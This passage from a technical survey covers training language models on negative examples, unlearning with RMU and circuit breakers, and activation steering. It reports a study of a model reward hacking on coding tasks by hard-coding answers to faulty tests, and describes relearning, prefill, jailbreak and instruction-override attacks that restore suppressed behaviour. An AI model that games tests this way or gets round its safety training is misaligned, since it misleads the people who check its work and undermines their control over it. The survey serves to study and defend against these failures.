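| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model can already find a correct answer within several attempts. The puzzle results support this. Llama's mathematics results fit less well, because Wu and colleagues consider Llama a weak match for mathematics, yet training on wrong answers helped it slightly more than training on correct ones. Negative-only training may do so much worse on the puzzles because about 99% of the model's answers there are wrong. A penalty then mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to another, whereas a rare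 correct answer gives the model something to repeat.

Negative-only training can fail in mathematics too. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that it made Qwen3-8B-Base produce garbled characters and damaged a Qwen model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Positive-only training also harmed both models, and Qwen3-8B-Base began guessing answers without showing any working. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training only matched DAPO at Pass@32. Their loss left out the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The best mix they found gave positive examples 0.5 times the weight of negative ones, though they didn't try a ratio as low as 0.1.

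*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the weighted variant on three sizes of Qwen3. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the variant beat GRPO on the smallest model (47.5% to 35.9%) and the largest (61.9% to 56.2%), but scored slightly lower on the middle one (52.1% to 53.1%). Lin and colleagues argue that penalising a whole answer is wasteful, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Their method weakens the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those in correct answers. It beat the weighted variant by 1.1 to 4.9 points.

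Improvements in Qwen2.5-Math-7B should be interpreted with particular caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that training this model on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could also reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards barely helped Llama or made it worse.

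Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped on a set of puzzles that neither model could reconstruct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that random rewards help only when the training prompts are narrow and the model already leans strongly towards the task. On either account, a higher MATH score is weak evidence that this model learned from the content of its mistakes. The comparison between the positive and negative halves is more reliable because both used the same model and problems, and it showed that only the positive half reduced variety.

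### Near misses

When a model samples its own wrong answers, many of them are near misses, which are plausible but incorrect. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that near misses are more useful than arbitrary errors. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers, using ordinary training for both. They then scored each option as follows:

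score = log p(option) under the copy trained on correct answers − log p(option) under the copy trained on wrong answers

The second copy learns to give wrong answers, and the subtraction happens only when the system chooses an option, so this isn't a negative-only objective. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the original model scored 60%, the copy trained on correct answers 66%, and the combination 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points with eight more training steps, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model, accuracy rose in much the same way.

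They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. One question asks which substance is a compound, and the correct answer is table salt. "Salt water" is a near miss, while "is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test. Near misses brought accuracy to about 81%, while unrelated answers brought it to about 70%.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for new questions, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may have a simpler cause. Subtracting the score given by a copy trained on unrelated text could cancel the advantage that common phrases have on any question. A copy trained on real wrong options may also learn how test writers phrase them. It is hard to generate answers with this method, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

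In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near misses in full mathematical solutions. They trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions by rewarding wrong final answers, correct formatting and reasoning that other models rated highly. They then used these solutions as the bad outputs in DPO, and the target model's own correct solutions as the good ones. Because DPO trains on pairs, the experiment tests the choice of bad examples, not negative-only training. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

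| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training with near misses scored 0.8 to 4.4 points higher than training with ordinary wrong answers. But it improved on the starting model by at most 0.55 points, which could easily be chance. Near misses resemble the correct solutions, and if their internal representations are similar too, DPO may make the correct solutions less likely.

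### The model's own outputs as anchors

No program can reliably check whether an answer is harmful or helpful, so a developer working on safety may have bad examples and nothing else. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derived an objective for this case from a simple identity. If all the outputs come from the reference model, then

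training on the good outputs = training on all outputs − training on the bad outputs

The term for all outputs becomes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the model needed this penalty when it learned only from bad outputs, but not when it learned only from good ones. The penalty has the same gradient as ordinary training on the reference model's own outputs, so it gives the model outputs to train toward, which bad examples don't provide.

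Distributional Dispreference Optimization, or D2O, uses such outputs directly. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, developed it because many of the answers that people had marked as preferred in safety datasets were themselves harmful. D2O keeps the human-labelled bad answers and replaces each preferred answer with 11 that the model writes itself, which serve as anchors:

L = −log σ(β × (average of log R(own answer)) − α × log R(bad))

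R is again the ratio to the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on bad answers to about 14,000 prompts. Other models scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Bad answers only, with an NPO-style loss | −0.91 | −13.49 |
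| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO with the model's own answers as the good ones | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| D2O, with anchors sampled without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |

The negative-only loss reduced harmfulness about as much as DPO on human-labelled pairs. Adding anchors more than doubled the reduction without lowering the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. But this result depended heavily on the instructions, some of them moral, that Duan and colleagues gave the model for writing the anchors. Without those instructions, harmfulness barely changed, as the last row shows. D2O is therefore still a kind of paired objective. People don't have to write good answers, but the developer describes good behaviour in the instructions instead.

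### The case for prohibitions

In the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, which reports no new experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that results like these follow from a general difference between preferences and prohibitions. When people choose the better of two answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, length and other qualities at once, and the right balance depends on who is asking. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture this, so a model trained on comparisons learns surface signs of quality, such as agreeing with the user (sycophancy).

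Cheng describes prohibitions as separate, finite in number and checkable. An annotator can decide whether an answer contradicts itself or reveals private information without judging its overall quality. Each new prohibition also only removes answers from the permitted set. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, nearly every remaining answer is acceptable. Cheng borrows here from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it.

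The idea of a shrinking set fits a list of rules better than a training loss, because lowering the probability of one output raises that of others, possibly including some that an earlier step suppressed. Blank replies and blanket refusals also break none of the prohibitions Cheng lists. Cheng relies on the model's earlier training to make the remaining answers good, and on SynLogic that training wasn't enough.

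The results in mathematics don't test the claimed difference either. The same program identifies correct and wrong answers, so both are equally easy to check, and the negative half's advantage came from preserving variety. Most of Cheng's other examples include some positive signal. D2O has its anchors, and KTO normally trains on desirable outputs as well. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model revises its own answers according to written principles, and the revisions can serve as good examples.

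Prohibitions can also depend on context more than Cheng acknowledges. A street address may be private information in one answer and a shop's contact details in another. Models over-refuse partly because they misjudge which requests a prohibition covers.

Cheng's practical proposal, which is narrower and easier to defend, is to use prohibitions only for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. Preference learning would handle helpfulness, creativity and tone, which may be hard to specify by what to avoid. One experiment by Duan and colleagues fits that division. When they used GPT-4o to select better anchors for D2O on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, harmfulness hardly changed, going from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

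## What changes inside the network?

Two models can refuse the same harmful request for different reasons. One may have lost the information needed to answer it, while the other still has the information but no longer uses it. Their refusals look the same, so researchers also examine the numbers each model computes before it responds.

### Neurons, directions and probes

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it reads. In GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, the list has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers, each of which adds to the values in it. The hidden embedding that DPO moves is this list after the last layer. The numbers a model computes as it runs are called activations, and the parameters that training sets are called weights.

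Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's list separately. The MLP consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key and a value. The key controls when the neuron is active, and the value is what it adds to the token's list:

activation = f(key · x)

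output = activation × value

Here x is the token's current list, and f is a fixed curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. If a neuron's value points in the direction of swear words, the neuron makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

Training can stop the swearing in two ways. It can change the neuron's value so that it no longer promotes swearing, which removes the representation, or it can leave the neuron alone and change its input, x. Suppose the neuron's key is (1, 0) and x is (2, 1), so the activation is nearly 2. If training alters earlier layers so that x becomes (−0.5, 1), the activation falls to about −0.15. The model now bypasses the neuron, but anything that changes x back will also bring back the swearing.

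To find out whether a model's activations contain certain information, such as whether a text is toxic, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. The probe's weights give a direction for toxicity in activation space. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for removal and bypassing in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe to detect toxic text, using about 560,000 online comments, and picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted insults or obscenities. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The good continuation was the model's own most likely one, and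 the bad one was generated by using the probe to push the model toward toxic text.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO barely changed the weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The weights of the toxic neurons also barely changed, but these neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from their keys.

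To undo the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic abilities rather than removing them.

The similarity of the weights is weak evidence, because the cosine similarity would still be 0.995 if training added a change one tenth as long as the original weights and at right angles to them. The reversal is better evidence, because it shows that the toxic neurons still work. But making those neurons ten times as sensitive would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the reversal doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

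Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested that explanation with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained four models with DPO on the same kind of pairs and recorded each neuron's average activation afterwards. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and measured toxicity. If those neurons were responsible for the drop in toxicity, this patch should have reproduced most of it.

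| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the effect. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sort neurons into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing toward toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. For example, a neuron that points away from toxicity adds a little toxicity if its activation is −0.10, and less if its activation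 rises to −0.08.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This partly follows from how the groups were defined, because they include only neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO. The groups cover all four combinations of two yes-or-no properties, so together they contain every such neuron, or 52% to 58% of the total. Most of the other neurons contributed more toxicity after DPO, and leaving them out probably explains why patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons than that four separate mechanisms exist.

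Another of their experiments avoids this selection because it doesn't use the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe and changed their activations by 1%, down for neurons pointing toward toxicity and up for those pointing away. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models. The text's word overlap with human-written continuations also fell by 5% to 13%, whereas DPO had hardly changed it. Many tiny changes can thus suppress toxicity, although the method assumes that toxicity lies along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

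### Losses that act on activations

DPO and NPO change activations only as a side effect of changing the probabilities of outputs. A developer can also define the loss on the activations themselves. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) does this by driving the activations on harmful text toward a random vector. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the WMDP test. The full loss is

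L = a × ‖h(harmful text) − c·u‖² + b × ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ for the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy. The double bars denote length. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c sets how far along it the target lies, and a and b weight the two terms. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

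RMU counts as training away from bad outputs because nobody writes good answers to the hazardous questions. But unlike gradient ascent, the first term of its loss has a minimum of zero and a definite target, which is a meaningless set of activations. What the model writes therefore depends on how the later layers process those activations.

On its own, the first term would be easiest to satisfy by sending every text to the same random vector, which would ruin the model. The retain term makes the model distinguish hazardous text from the rest, so the choice of harmless text matters. RMU's developers used biology papers and computer code as the hazardous text, and got better results with Wikipedia articles as the harmless text than with material on related subjects. Even so, the model lost some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

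An earlier version of the method chose the direction by taking the activations for a prompt that told the model it was a novice on a hazardous subject and subtracting those for a prompt that told it it was an expert. It lowered the chat model Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the same model, the gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5% but cut MMLU accuracy to 45.2%.

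With the random direction, accuracy on hazardous questions was also close to chance. To check whether the model still contained the knowledge, RMU's developers trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. This is stronger evidence of removal than a refusal would be, though it covers only information that a linear classifier can read.

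*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness, using Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still unlearned the hazardous material and did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With a meaningful target, the loss trains the model toward something desirable, even without examples of good answers.

Circuit breakers don't need a target vector. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the activations on harmful text to be at right angles to what they were:

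L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h(harmful text), h₀(harmful text))) + c₂ × ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖

The cosine is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and 0 when their activations are at a right angle. Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero means the first term stops pushing the activations apart once they reach a right angle. If the original activations were (3, 4), then (4, −3) would satisfy this term, and so would any vector at a larger angle. The loss therefore specifies only where the activations should not point.

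Circuit breakers still depend on the retain term, whose weight increases during training. After t of T steps, the weight on the harmful text, c₁, is α(1 − t/2T) and the weight on the retain term, c₂, is αt/2T, so only the harmful text counts at first and the two terms have equal weight at the end. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added refusals to its retain set to preserve that behaviour. They also removed the requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers, because the requests would have triggered refusals instead of the harmful activations they wanted to change. The loss doesn't use pairs of good and bad answers, but the retain set provides examples of good behaviour.

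The loss acts on the text of harmful answers, so it should still work after an answer has begun, when refusal training has little effect. The results fit this. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a harmful answer, the original Llama complied 84.9% of the time, and the version with circuit breakers did so 3.3% of the time. The average compliance rate over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and a score for conversation quality hardly changed.

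Suppressing harmful activations can create a new weakness. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models can fail on a harmless question if it contains a single token from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares this to a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. On this account, the model has learned to disrupt its activations when certain words appear, and it may still have the knowledge associated with those words.

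Dang and colleagues also argue that RMU and NPO do much the same thing. If small random noise with variance μ disturbs the activations, the prediction loss on the harmful text rises on average by about

(μ/2) × (sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions)

Randomising the activations raises the expected loss on harmful text wherever the loss curves upward, making that text less likely, as NPO does. This reasoning relies on an approximation that holds only for small disturbances, and RMU's target can be far from the original activations. Two methods can also have the same effect on the loss while changing different parts of the network.

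### Comparisons on the same data

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares positive-only training, DPO and a loss called "unlearning" in small models trained on an artificial language. Each prompt in this language combines a task with an object, because whether a request is harmful depends on both. Designing a bomb is harmful, for example, but designing a bicycle or explaining the history of bombs is not. The unlearning loss combines ordinary training on the good output with gradient ascent on the bad one, so it isn't negative-only.

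All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe prompts. The changes moved the activations for those prompts toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a layer turns into zero. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those of safe prompts, so the changes hardly affected them and the model carried out the harmful task. This is another form of bypassing, and it occurred whether or not training included bad outputs.

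The closest comparison of NPO and DPO comes from Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They trained Gemma-2B and two sizes of GPT-2 on the toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues created. Their version of NPO included ordinary training on the non-toxic continuations, so both methods trained on the same good outputs. The experiment therefore tests the effect of comparing good and bad outputs in the loss, but it can't show what NPO does alone.

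The two methods changed the network in much the same way. Both changed the weights only slightly, and changed later layers more than early ones. On a sample prompt, both made small changes to the activations of many tokens in many layers. The neurons whose activations changed most were those pointing strongly toward or away from toxicity, which fits the account of Yang and colleagues. RMU and circuit breakers, applied with the same data, mainly affected the later layers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose early layers stayed stable even when the loss included gradient ascent.

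Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues designed REPO to remove the representation of toxicity. A small classifier predicts from a token's activations whether the token comes from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation, and the model learns to make the two kinds of activations indistinguishable. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the non-toxic text close to its original ones. Like DPO, REPO uses pairs, but it applies the contrast to activations.

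REPO's changes were larger than those of DPO and NPO and mostly affected the toxic tokens. Its learning rate was two to ten times higher, which could partly explain why its changes were larger. A single small classifier can fail to detect information that the model still contains, so the attacks in the next table are a better test of removal.

For the relearning attack, the researchers trained each model for three passes over ten of the toxic examples. The other attack targets the kind of offset Lee and colleagues described. It computes the average difference between the original and trained models' activations at each layer and removes that direction while the trained model runs. The table shows toxicity on prompts from outside the training data. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513, and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

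| Method | GPT-2 Medium, no attack | After relearning | Offset deleted | Gemma-2B, no attack | After relearning | Offset deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.248 |
| NPO with training on good outputs | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.442 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.357 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.415 |
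| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 |

Further training can often bring back suppressed behaviour, whichever kind of loss suppressed it. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO and NPO were about equally vulnerable to both attacks. In Gemma-2B, NPO had barely reduced toxicity before the attacks, so the small rise in toxicity after them is weak evidence of durability.

In GPT-2 Medium, deleting the offset undid about a third of the improvement from DPO and NPO and all of the improvement from RMU. In Gemma-2B, it had almost no effect on any method. A single direction per layer is therefore at most part of the explanation, and how much it explains depends on the model.

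Methods that act on activations did not guarantee removal either. After relearning, the models trained with RMU and circuit breakers were more toxic than the DPO model in both cases. Both methods were designed for hazardous knowledge and harmful answers in larger chat models, and they may not suit offensive language in small ones.

### Does a negative term move the weights in a different direction?

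*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared how six losses changed the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems. A stronger model had written four solutions to each problem. Ordinary training on all the solutions changed the weights in almost the same direction as ordinary training on only the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

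An offline version of GRPO used the same solutions and learning rate as ordinary training, but made solutions less likely if they scored well below the average for their problem. The two methods' updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which means that about two thirds of GRPO's update, by length, was at right angles to the ordinary one. So making answers less likely seems to change the network differently from leaving them out. But GRPO also gives correct solutions more weight on hard problems than on easy ones, which could explain some of the difference.

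A low cosine similarity between two updates doesn't necessarily mean that the training methods differ. Two runs of the same loss with different random starting values had a similarity as low as 0.07, close to the similarity of about 0.06 between DPO's update and ordinary training's. The main direction in which each update changes a layer's output is more informative. It agreed almost perfectly between random starts (0.99) and hardly at all between DPO and ordinary training (0.11).

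Even that difference may not come from the loss alone. DPO used about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods used 75,000 solutions, and its learning rate was one tenth of theirs. Its update was about one thirteenth the size of the update from ordinary training. DPO barely changed accuracy on grade-school mathematics, from 94.0% to 94.2%, while ordinary training lowered it to 87.6%. DPO may have preserved the model's ability mainly because it changed the model very little.

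Nikolich and colleagues also compared activations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold two models' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale. The score between offline GRPO and ordinary training was about 0.85 in the final layer. The score between DPO and offline GRPO was about 0.45 over roughly the last third of the layers, so DPO's small weight changes had large effects on the activations there.

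None of these comparisons includes a negative-only loss. A high CKA score also doesn't mean behaviour stayed the same. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained LLaVA, a model that reads text and images, to unlearn harmful text. Attacks using images then succeeded 1% of the time, down from 86%, but the activations for harmful images still had a CKA of 0.95 with the original model's.

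## Does a steering vector need both good and bad examples?

The training methods described so far change a model's weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. The usual way to make the vector is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, record the activations at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other:

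v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

Researchers call this the difference-in-means vector. When the model answers a new prompt, the developer replaces the activations h with

h + αv

The steering strength α sets how far the activations move. A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it.

The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes Activation Addition, an early method that takes the difference between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), this method changes a single token position, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs and steers every token the model generates.

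### What the subtraction removes

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and harmful examples average (10, 3) while harmless ones average (10, 1). The difference is (0, 2), which contains only what separates the two groups. Subtracting it from a harmful activation of (10, 3) gives (10, 1), the harmless average. A developer with only harmful examples might subtract their average instead. This would give (0, 0), removing the harmful part but also the 10 that is necessary for all text.

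Real activations also have a large shared part. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each vocabulary token in GPT-2 and compared these with the average over all tokens. In the last layer, the distance between a token's average and the overall average was typically only 0.3 times the length of the latter. In the early and middle layers, the distance was about 0.8 times that length, so the shared part is large there but less dominant than in the example.

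Removing the shared part doesn't require examples of the opposite behaviour. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average activation on general text instead. If general text averages (10, 1.2), subtracting it from the harmful average of (10, 3) leaves (0, 1.8), which points in the same direction as (0, 2).

Jorgensen and colleagues used examples of behaviour they wanted. They made vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the words closest to each. Without centring, all three vectors gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector gave "victorious". They also steered GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. A centred vector made from affectionate text reduced toxicity more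 than the uncentred version did. It also did better than a vector made by subtracting "Hate" from "Love", although that vector used just one pair of words.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a similar method for unwanted traits such as "evil". They averaged 500 texts showing the trait and subtracted the average of 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. As the steering strength rose, a judge model usually detected the trait in a larger share of answers. A vector for a bad behaviour therefore needs a baseline, but the baseline can be ordinary text.

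Subtracting a good example that closely matches the bad one can remove more unrelated content from a steering vector than subtracting ordinary text does. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3.5-27B cheats on coding tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers that a faulty test expects. They made one vector from passages in which the model decided to cheat and another from passages in which it declined to, using the rest of the same transcripts as the baseline for both. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although they represent opposite decisions. They suspect that the shared part relates to finishing a task, since both decisions usually come just before the model acts. Steering against the cheating vector alone might therefore also discourage the model from finishing. Subtracting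 the declining vector from the cheating vector removes the shared part.

### Vectors found by training

A developer can also find a steering vector by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. Meek and colleagues credit this approach to Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who trained each vector on a single example. Promotion trains the vector to minimise the ordinary prediction loss on a chosen output, as positive-only training does for the weights, and suppression trains it to minimise the unlikelihood penalty on an unwanted one. Mixed steering adds the two losses, so it uses both good and bad outputs, but unlike DPO it doesn't compare their probabilities. Suppression alone has the usual weakness of a negative-only objective, because a vector that turns the answer into nonsense also satisfies it.

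Meek and colleagues used mixed steering, with 108 passages in which the model committed to cheating as the bad outputs. Each came with six short good outputs in which the model declined to cheat. To keep a few examples from pushing the vector so far that the text became incoherent, they replaced each output's loss L with

max(0, L − λ)²

An output's influence on training fades as its loss approaches the target λ and disappears once the loss falls below it. NPO's weight fades in a similar way.

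The researchers tested the vectors on problems whose tests the model could pass only by cheating. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted ones. Adding the mixed vector reduced cheating to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems. Putting rules against cheating in the prompt reduced cheating to 2%.

They also tried capping, which changes an activation only when it goes too far in the unwanted direction. With v scaled to length 1 and a threshold τ, capping replaces h with

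h − max(0, v·h − τ) × v

In the earlier example, v would be (0, 1). With τ at 2, capping changes the harmful activation from (10, 3) to (10, 2) and leaves the harmless one at (10, 1), whereas subtracting (0, 2) from every activation would change the harmless one to (10, −1). Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing how many original problems the model solved. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them, especially since only one model was tested.

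### One vector for both directions

Reference-free preference steering, or RePS, trains a single vector to promote a concept when added and to suppress it when removed. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained it on pairs of answers to the same instruction. One answer mentions a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other is ordinary. The answer that mentions the bridge counts as the good output while the vector is added, and the ordinary answer counts as the good output while the vector is removed. In each case RePS computes

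D = w × (average log p per token of the good output) − (average log p per token of the bad output)

and the full loss is

L = −log σ(D with the vector added) − log σ(D with the vector removed)

where σ is again the logistic function. The weight w is the larger of 1 and log q(bad) − log q(good), with q the probability under the unsteered model, so a good output that the model finds very unlikely gets a stronger push. Removing the vector means deleting the part of the activation that points along it, which is the same as capping with τ at 0.

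An older method, BiPO, trains a steering vector with DPO's loss, which measures both answers against a reference model. Wu and colleagues think this limits how well the vector can steer, because steering can require answers that are very unlikely under the original model, such as an answer about programming that mentions a bridge.

The table shows how well each method introduced 500 concepts into the answers of Gemma-2 models. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

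| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| BiPO | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Promotion only | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Written instruction, no vector | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Promotion alone, which trains only on answers containing the concept, achieved most of RePS's performance. On two larger Gemma-3 models, the two differed by at most 0.04. BiPO, which trains on pairs as RePS does, did far worse than promotion alone, so the form of the loss mattered more than whether the data came in pairs.

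Wu and colleagues then used the same vectors with a negative strength to keep concepts out of the answers. Vectors trained only to promote a concept also suppressed it when reversed. They did slightly better than RePS on the Gemma-2 models but worse on the Gemma-3 models. On the 12B Gemma-3 model, they scored 0.91 and RePS scored 1.04.

A written instruction to avoid the concept worked better than either vector until the user told the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS then scored 0.87, while an instruction placed before the request scored 0.43. This attack targets written instructions, so it favours a vector. The concepts tested were topics and formatting rules, which may be easier to suppress than harmful behaviour.

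### Promoting useful activations or suppressing unhelpful ones

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares promotion with suppression in a different sense. Its method, AUSteer, scales individual activations instead of training a vector to make an output more or less likely. AUSteer runs the model on up to 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers and picks at most 100 activations that differ most consistently between the two. It multiplies an activation by 1 + αr if the activation is higher for the correct answer in most pairs, and by 1 − αr if it is higher for the incorrect answer in most pairs, where r is the share of pairs in that majority. The suppression version shrinks the activations that differ least consistently.

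The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaMA2-7B-Chat on three tests of commonsense reasoning.

| Steering | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| Suppression | 73.4 | 71.6 | 53.1 |
| Promotion | 75.6 | 82.8 | 53.3 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that promotion is consistently better. The advantage is large on COPA, which asks about causes and effects, but only 0.2 points on WinoGrande.

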